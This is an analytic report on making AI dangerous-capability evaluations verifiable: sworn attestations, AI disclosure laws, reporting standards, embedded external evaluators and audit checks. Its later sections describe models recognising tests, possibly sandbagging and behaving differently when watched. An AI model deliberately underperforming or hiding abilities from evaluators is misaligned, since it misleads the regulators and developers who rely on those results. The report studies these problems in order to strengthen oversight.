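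Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. An earlier version would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law does not. According to a later Assembly analysis, other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added an exemption for statements made in good faith.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, requires large developers releasing a new model to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the part that outside evaluators played, but it doesn't require anyone to sign or swear to the results. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They can redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but must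 explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The ban on misleading statements covers more than perjury does. If Heron-3's developer published only the 19% score and said it was below the threshold, the statement would be true, but the Attorney General could argue that it misled readers who didn't know about the grader's errors.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act also penalise companies for false information:

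| Law | What it punishes | Who answers for it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal perjury law | A material statement that the signer doesn't believe | The signer | Five years in prison, plus a fine |
| California SB 53 | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | The company | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | False statements; failure to file required reports | The company | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
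| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied on request, through intent or negligence | The company | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 through civil lawsuits, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The law's "large" developers have revenues above $500 million a year, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. A European fine could be much larger, up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and the European Commission could impose one for carelessness as well as for lying.

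California's SB 813 adds only the voluntary status for organisations that verify AI systems. Neither it nor the other three AI laws appears to require a sworn statement about an evaluation, a personal signature on the results or an independent audit of the run. A developer could choose to ask for Kerr's statement, but an agency would have to write a rule to require it.

### Would the threat of prison change anything?

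Prosecutors may never charge anyone over such a statement. The U.S. Department of Justice manual describes the case law on these declarations as extremely limited. To convict Kerr, prosecutors would have to persuade a jury that she knew a technical claim in the statement was false. If she sent the statement to a federal agency, knowingly lying in it could be a crime even without an oath, with the same usual maximum of five years in prison.

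Company accounts offer some evidence about the effects of personal certification, which American executives have had to provide since 2002. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent reports. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that banks' share prices rose unusually on the day their chief executives certified. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) studied a wider group of companies and found no sign that investors valued certification. Investors may have learned more from certification at banks because banks' accounts are hard for outsiders to judge. AI evaluations are also hard to judge from outside, but both studies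 measured whether investors believed the accounts, not whether the accounts became more accurate.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made personal certification permanent in July 2002, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false report. An early test of the law was HealthSouth, a hospital company that had inflated its profits for years. Its finance chief, Weston Smith, signed a false certification that August, later pleaded guilty and testified that he had at first balked at signing. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, also signed, but he said his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

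The threat of prison did not stop the fraud at HealthSouth, and it would probably not do better in AI. But it did cause hesitation in Smith, who knew the numbers were false. Scrushy could plausibly claim ignorance, and so could an AI executive who swore to the details of a run. The oath is most likely to matter when the signer, like Kerr, knows enough to refuse and can't easily blame someone else.

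### Keeping the signer specific

Legal risk can also make people say less. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum post, argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces the legal risk, but a cautious lawyer would still prefer a vague phrase like "industry best practice" to a specific figure like "76 of 400".

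Securities regulators limited this problem by prescribing the words of the executives' certification, which companies may not change. But every company files nearly the same text, so a reader learns little from it. An AI regulator could prescribe Kerr's 13 paragraphs but leave blanks for the hashes, counts and departures. A signer who didn't know a number would have to say so in the statement and explain why.

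Kerr must also be free to refuse to sign. If the developer could then quietly ask a more willing colleague, readers would see only the colleague's signature. The run register should therefore record everyone the developer asked to sign for each run, and any refusal, with the reason in the refuser's own words.

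## What the report must disclose, and how an outsider checks it

Most people will read about Heron-3 in its developer's model report and never see Kerr's statement or the exhibits behind it. The report must include enough information for them to interpret a score of 19%. A few outsiders with access to the records have to check that the report, the statement and the records are consistent.

### What the reporting standards ask for

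McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies for their standard, STREAM. Its checklist has 28 questions in six groups, and some of the questions are alternatives for different kinds of test. Several are about the reasoning behind a result, including which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, how long the company allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and whether anyone notably disagreed.

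*What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), lists the minimum that evaluators should disclose for any kind of evaluation: the purpose of the test, the method, the model's specifications, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gathers published results from many places, puts them into one format and flags what is missing. The tool gives no grades, so readers decide how much a gap matters.

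| Field | STREAM | ISED | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version | Version and settings | One standard name for each model |
| Elicitation | Techniques; active safeguards | Prompts and settings | Temperature and token limit; for agents, also the harness, plan and limits |
| Grader | Process; agreement with people or other graders | Scoring method; extent of human checks | Scoring rule; settings of any AI judge |
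| Uncertainty | Measures of uncertainty; number of runs | Confidence interval | Gaps between different reporters' scores |
| Advance plan | Whether the company registered what would falsify its conclusions | Not mentioned | Link to a registered plan |
| Who tested | Not in the checklist | Conflicts of interest | Developer, outsider or both |

ISED describes its own advice as consistent with the reporting part of NIST's draft AI 800-2.

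Under ISED, almost every score should have a confidence interval. For Heron-3, chance variation between attempts alone gives an interval of about 15% to 23%, which includes the 20% threshold. ISED's interval would be wider because it also covers similar tasks. A report that gave only "19%, below the threshold" would hide how close the result was.

Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3 of its safety chapter requires tests to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. A test is internally valid if its result is true of the setting tested and doesn't come from a fault in the method. It is externally valid if the result also holds outside the test setting. It is reproducible if someone else gets consistent results using the same inputs and conditions.

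Kerr's statement would support reproducibility, because it identifies the exact specification, checkpoint and scoring script. It would partly support internal validity, through the calibration record and the departure log. It would not support external validity, which she expressly declines to claim. She could also back the STREAM answers about the model version, safeguards, grader and number of runs, but not the company's account of the threat or its conclusion about risk.

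None of these standards appears to call for a hash of the checkpoint, a numbered list of every run, the operators' test results or the signature of a responsible person. STREAM comes closest with its question about the number of runs, but a company could answer by counting only the runs behind the published figure. Reuel and colleagues left decisions made before and during a run to other documents, such as registered plans. They feared that demanding information that leaves no published trace would discourage evaluators. Their choice is sensible for a public database, but it leaves out most of what an attestation covers.

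### How published results measure up

Reuel and colleagues applied their tool to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They counted each combination of model, benchmark and metric once, then checked whether the public record included a few basic settings needed to repeat the test. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations. The token limit was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. Tests of AI agents, which are the most like Heron-3's, had the least complete records. Every one lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

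Developers disclosed less than outsiders did. Across the 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both had reported results, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. The typical benchmark had documentation equivalent to about three of the tool's 28 fields, and none had a link to a registered plan.

Readers can seldom compare scores from different organisations, because only one organisation reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those gaps may be chance, because the 5% threshold does not account for sampling error, and two honest runs of a 100-question test can easily differ by that much.

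The survey probably undercounts the settings that companies disclose. Reuel and colleagues collected results through automatic converters, scraped leaderboards and public contributions, so a setting that a company mentions only in a PDF's text could count as missing. The survey also covers public benchmarks of all kinds, while companies often use private tests for weapons capabilities. It is better evidence that readers can't easily find the settings than that developers of dangerous-capability tests never disclose them.

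A complete form can still mislead. McCaslin and colleagues warn about reports that give results only for models with their safeguards on. They also note that companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and worry about similar selection in safety tests.

### Do the results support the claims?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued more broadly in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that companies usually don't explain why their results show that a model is safe. Models often perform well on these evaluations. If a model beats experts on most of a biology test, for example, a reader needs to know what score would have worried the company.

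Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a recent case in which METR could compare the public version with a private one. METR reviewed the section on AI that speeds up AI research, which covered whether Anthropic's research was going twice as fast as it otherwise would. The public version described the work as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

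METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The charge is half right here. Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk held up under review, but its public wording about the threshold was firmer than its private evidence supported. This example covers only one section of one report, and that section is about the pace of research, not a test like Heron-3's. Anthropic had also invited the reviewer, and reports that nobody checks may be worse.

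A sworn statement would have helped fix the wording only if it had to include the uncertainty, as Kerr's does when she gives the corrected estimate of 23% along with the score of 19%. Without that requirement, someone could truthfully swear that 1.97 is less than 2.

### What a developer may hold back

ISED accepts secrecy for datasets that could help someone build a weapon, for accounts of how testers got past a model's safeguards, and for questions that later models might learn in training.

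ISED proposes matching the level of detail to the audience. The public might get a description of how the evaluators built and checked a dataset, with invented examples in place of real ones. A government institute could see the sensitive material under controls, and the model's developer would get the detailed findings needed to fix the weaknesses. ISED also proposes withholding part of each test set from publication, and considers impartial bodies well suited to keeping that part. It does not specify how much to withhold, but says that only a large share would substantially reduce the risk of models training on the questions.

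Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

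His argument has some force, but it also suits a company that wants to protect its lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. Given the limits on disclosure, METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

These reasons justify withholding much less of a statement like Kerr's. None of her 13 paragraphs would help anyone break into a computer. A developer can keep its tasks, prompts and transcripts private and still publish the hashes, the list of runs, the departures, and the four counts that compare the grader with a person. A developer that redacts those should have to explain why.

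### Checking Heron-3's run

Suppose a regulator sends an outside expert to check Kerr's statement. The expert starts with the hashes, because the other checks are wasted if the files are not from the run. The outside body that received the hashes of the specification and the log sends them directly to the expert, who recomputes both from the developer's files.

The expert then hashes the weights with their own program, because a developer could send two matching hashes just by copying one. The expert compares the result with the specification, the loading log and the copy that customers will use. The last comparison matters because outsiders often test unfinished models. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of early checkpoints, going back to GPT-4.

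The expert next checks the run register for gaps in the numbering, then adds up the tokens in the logs of all four runs. Suppose the logs total 1.5 billion tokens, but the test servers' records show 1.9 billion. The 400 million tokens missing from the logs would be enough for at least 200 attempts, or half a run, even if each attempt used its full budget of 2 million. Calibration scripts and engineers' experiments might explain the gap, but the developer should have to show what used the tokens.

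The expert then re-marks a random sample of transcripts. If a fraction p of all transcripts is mis-scored, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 5%, a sample of 59 has a just over 95% chance of including at least one mis-scored transcript, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. A sample of 58 falls slightly short of 95%. The formula assumes a very large collection, and with only 400 attempts, a sample of 55 is enough.

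The figure of 59 transcripts assumes the expert recognises every error. An expert who overlooks a quarter of the mis-scored transcripts would need to check 79. Finding no errors in 59 would show that an error rate of 5% or more is unlikely, but not that every mark is correct.

For Heron-3, even a 5% error rate is too high, because four missed successes would bring the model to the threshold. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four, the expert would have to re-mark 170 of the 324 attempts that the grader failed. A sample of 59 is a good way to catch a careless grader, but when a score is this close to the threshold, the expert might as well re-mark all the failures.

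The expert should choose the sample, and only after the outside body has the hash of the log. Otherwise the developer could supply 59 clean transcripts or edit the chosen ones. The expert should also mark the transcripts before seeing the grader's marks.

The expert then reruns part of the test. Running the flag-checking program on the saved answers should reproduce all 400 marks exactly. The model's behaviour will vary, so repeating ten tasks with ten attempts each is a much cruder check. If the true success rate on those tasks is 19%, two properly run sets of 100 attempts could differ by up to about 11 points by chance. A repeat could therefore expose a wrong checkpoint or a badly broken server but would probably miss a small fault.

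Interviews come last because the expert draws the questions from the records. The expert might ask the engineer who stopped run 2 how they noticed the wrong checkpoint, and whether they had already seen its score. The expert should ask each operator separately whether they ran the tasks anywhere else, saw the final tasks during tuning, or heard anyone suggest leaving something out. If two operators disagree, the expert can go back to the logs.

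### How much access the checks need

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access. At level 1, evaluators can only send prompts to the model and read its answers, and they receive minimal information about it. Level 2 offers partial access to the model's internals and substantial information. Level 3 offers full access and comprehensive information.

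The expert checking Heron-3 needs an unusual combination of limited model access and extensive information. Model access could be close to level 1 if a trusted program hashes the weights, because the expert can repeat the tasks using only prompts and answers. The information must be nearer to level 3, including full transcripts, server records and conversations with staff, because an evaluator could hold a copy of Heron-3's weights and still know nothing about a discarded run.

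*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) rates audits on a scale of AI Assurance Levels, from 1, a time-limited audit, to 4, continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. One visit to Heron-3's developer would be nearer the bottom of this scale. The developer keeps most of the records that the expert reads, so a determined fraud could pass all five checks. The checks would still make fraud harder, because anyone attempting it would have to make the logs, the server records and the operators' answers agree.

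### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, few outsiders could have carried out these checks at a large AI company. When METR assessed several such companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

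Agreeing on the terms was harder. Both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters story that NDTV ran as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They worried about trade secrets, but what a company considers a trade secret may also be evidence about a model's risks.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, has published the most detail about its terms:

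| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| Staff | Can share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | OpenAI approves a list; Apollo must involve it before substantive talks with anyone else |
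| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance; no veto on publication | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| Evaluator's reply | May say whether it thinks the redactions were justified | May explain how they limit its conclusions |

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives most of Anthropic's terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the pilot at OpenAI. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. SecureBio, at the lowest level, reviews a narrow subject and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

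Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners. He thinks the agreements may satisfy the White House accord, but not Altman's promise of employee-level access. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for often approving members of the assessors' teams (the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list.

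Under one of Apollo's terms, it can publish what it learns from a conversation with an employee only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This could produce useful attestations, because OpenAI would have to either confirm a specific fact or openly refuse. But it also lets OpenAI block publication of an employee's account that Apollo can't confirm independently. Kerr's operators make their own declarations, so her developer could not block them in the same way.

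### Who pays, and who chooses

METR takes no payment for these assessments and relies on donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It does accept free access and tokens from the companies, and it used the tokens mostly to analyse data for its report on Anthropic's pace of research. That work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

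Donations remove one conflict of interest, but the company still decides whom to admit. An evaluator that published harsh findings might not be invited back, even if nobody had paid it. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators rule out equity in the company and financial dependence on it, but they don't address this problem. A regulator could address it by choosing the evaluator and charging the company.

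Goodfire analyses models' internal workings, and its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a reader shouldn't give it as much weight as an independent check.

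### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

Outsiders depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

He wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes him as adding, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang feared that the remaining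 staff would learn from the dismissals to keep quiet.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. A spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to third-party evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

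Neither side appears to have published evidence that would settle the matter. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and OpenAI may have had reasons it can't discuss. But an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, so the easiest way to stay safe is to say very little.

Before the expert arrives, Heron-3's developer could reduce that fear by giving every operator a written list of what they may not discuss and promising not to penalise them for anything else they say about the run. The expert should see the same list and interview the operators without a manager in the room. Kerr's search for unregistered runs relied partly on asking her colleagues, and someone who kept quiet when she asked might tell the expert more.

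## What a correctly run test still does not show

If every sentence in Nadia Kerr's statement is true, Heron-3's developer tested the right checkpoint, disclosed the departures and correctly counted 76 successes in 400 attempts. A regulator could still be wrong to conclude that Heron-3 is poor at hacking.

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) give the example of a personality questionnaire, whose extraversion score has to correlate with extraverted behaviour in real life. They doubt that questionnaires work for AI agents, because picking an answer to a short hypothetical question is very different from acting on a stream of emails and files. They leave capability tests aside, but these need construct validity too. Heron-3's score has construct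 validity only if better hackers get higher scores.

The 40 tasks could measure a model's skill against practice machines very well and still be a poor guide to how well it would attack a company with a security team.

### Tasks that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Three experts reviewed each problem before it was included. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that 59.4% of 138 audited problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. One test, for example, required a function name that the problem never mentioned.

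OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 runs, so such flaws are probably less common in the rest of the set. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500. The audit left out the problems that o3 consistently solved, which is where most tests that accept bad solutions would be.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and only those were reviewed further. AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while software engineers found 249. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

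Some of these flaws raise scores, because a test that checks too little lets an incomplete solution pass. The leading models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers are right, only 66% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed many broken tasks. Models may also have seen the answers. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

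Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Together these were 42% of the original 350 problems. This figure covers the whole benchmark, unlike OpenAI's 59.4%.

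Kerr's calibration record could easily fail to show such flaws, because her scripts, which passed all 40 tasks, already contained the answers. Suppose the prompts for six tasks leave out a detail that nobody could guess. The scripts would still pass, but Heron-3 would fail all 60 attempts at those tasks. Its 76 successes would then come from the other 340 attempts, and its score on those would be 22.4%, above the 20% threshold.

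The developer can find such tasks by asking people who haven't seen the answers to solve each one from the prompt alone. As with the transcripts, the developer should check successes as well as failures.

### What more effort might reach

Heron-3 scored 19% with one set of tools, ten attempts per task and 2 million tokens per attempt. It might score higher with more tools, attempts or tokens.

Some benchmarks state the limits under which models were tested. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each of 68 unsolved mathematics problems, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Epoch AI also limits each model to one attempt and 72 hours per problem, and lists solutions from other attempts separately. The 3% score therefore applies to a budget of $300 per problem, and nobody can work out from it how the model would score with $30,000.

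More attempts can matter as much as a bigger budget. Suppose Heron-3 has a 1% chance of success each time it tries a certain task. A test that gave it ten attempts would record no successes about 90% of the time, and the task would appear to be beyond its ability. An attacker who used it to make 300 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Some real targets would notice the failures and lock the attacker out, but others would not.

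The developer can reduce this uncertainty by running the test at several budgets. If Heron-3 scores 11% with half a million tokens, 15% with 1 million and 19% with 2 million, each doubling adds four points, and the next would probably take the score past the threshold. If the score had stopped rising at 1 million, the budget would be less of a worry. Better tools or further training might still raise the score, so an expert would also want to see the evidence of the operators' skill.

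### Models that recognise a test

AI models can often tell a test from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Unlike a driver's breath in a breath-alcohol test, a model may therefore behave differently when it is being tested.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked which were tests. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC here is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled its transcripts from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, as tests about 60% of the time with one wording of the question and at least 95% of the time with another.

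A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. How often models do this without being told to is less clear. Li and colleagues measured only whether models could recognise a test when asked, and could not check whether the models answered honestly.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they believe they are being tested. In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation, which greatly reduced the measured bias in almost every model. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were being tested. Neither result concerns hacking or shows that a model would hide its skill at it.

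Reading transcripts reveals test recognition only if the model writes it down. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of the transcripts from one alignment test, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), the rate was below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Actual recognition rates could be higher, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

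*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, this awareness mainly undermines low scores, because a model can fail a task on purpose but can't solve one without the skill or a way to cheat.

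More realistic tasks would make tests harder to recognise. The developer could also briefly train a copy of Heron-3 on similar tasks. A large jump in the score after little training would suggest that the model already had the ability. A third approach is to adjust the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. Hua and colleagues used this to make a model behave during a test as it did with real users, although they had first trained that model to behave differently in the two settings. It is uncertain how well the method would work on a model that had learned to behave differently by itself.

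### From the test to the harm

Even a model that performs at its full ability on well-made tasks might be little use to an attacker. The best public evidence on this is a randomised trial in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through five tasks. Together the tasks modelled how someone might make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a laboratory virus in place of a dangerous one.

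About half the participants had only the internet. The rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their misuse classifiers off. The researchers had chosen these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6.

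The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A similar trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people completed the step with AI than without it. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison would have been.

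The models' benchmark scores may have overstated how much the models would help novices, because experts write the questions, and novices don't know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. The models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences. About 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

None of this makes the trial good evidence that AI is safe. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and the participants had four hours of training in using them. A terrorist group might have more skilled members and newer models. But it would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial's participants did not have to do.

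The trial was unusually well documented, and a supervisor could have attested to nearly everything about how it ran, but its result leaves open whether AI makes a novice more dangerous. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers also disclosed that they had lowered the standard for producing the virus after the laboratory work but before learning who was in which group.

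Larger trials with newer models and more experienced participants would narrow the gap. Such trials are too slow and expensive for a developer to repeat for every checkpoint, but it could run one occasionally to find out which cheaper tests best predict success in the laboratory.

### After the test

Kerr's statement will remain true but become less useful. If the developer trains Heron-3 further, the new checkpoint will have a different hash, so readers can tell that the statement doesn't cover it. New tools or a larger token budget don't change the hash, so readers are more likely to miss them. For example, a customer could connect the tested checkpoint to a better network scanner and allow it 20 million tokens per attempt.

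The available AI models can change during a test. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the biology trial was running, and the researchers gave participants access to both.

The developer should therefore say which changes would require a new test. How soon it should retest depends partly on how far the model scored below the threshold. Heron-3 scored only one point below, so any improvement in its tools should be enough reason to retest. A model that scored 2% could probably wait longer.

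### Why high and low scores are unequal evidence

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe with respect to that danger, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. But if it can't answer even basic questions, it is unlikely to be much help with the harder steps.

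Suppose an expert thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. The developer tests it on an easy step that any dangerous model should manage. With good elicitation, a dangerous model passes 98% of the time and a harmless one 60%. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 50% to about 5%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 62%.

Poor elicitation removes much of this advantage. Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless before the test. If a dangerous model would pass only 70% of the time and a harmless one 40%, a failure leaves a 33% chance that the model is dangerous. The step also has to be one the attacker needs the model for. A group that includes a microbiologist doesn't need AI to explain basic laboratory technique.

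Heron-3's result differs from this kind of failure because its tasks are not all easy first steps, and it broke into the target 76 times. Those successes are good evidence that it can carry out some attacks, provided it didn't cheat or already know the answers. Its 324 failures are weaker evidence of what it can't do, because it might have succeeded in some of those attempts with a larger budget or better prompts.

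A high score is therefore better evidence than a low one about whether a model can do the tasks, but a low score can be better evidence about whether it could cause the harm. A developer that wants to rule out a danger should choose steps that are easy and necessary, and try hard to help the model pass them. To show that a model is dangerous, the developer needs something closer to the biology trial.

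### Whether behavioural tests can support safety claims

In a May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and company policies on AI. They argue that such documents increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, or that its capacity for catastrophic harm is limited, and that tests which only observe a model's behaviour can't provide this evidence. A model that hides an ability throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that never had it, and running more tests of the same kind would not tell the two apart.

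They accept that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present and are often adequate for narrow, moderate-risk claims. For claims that something is absent, they also want evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The researchers who ran it had access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

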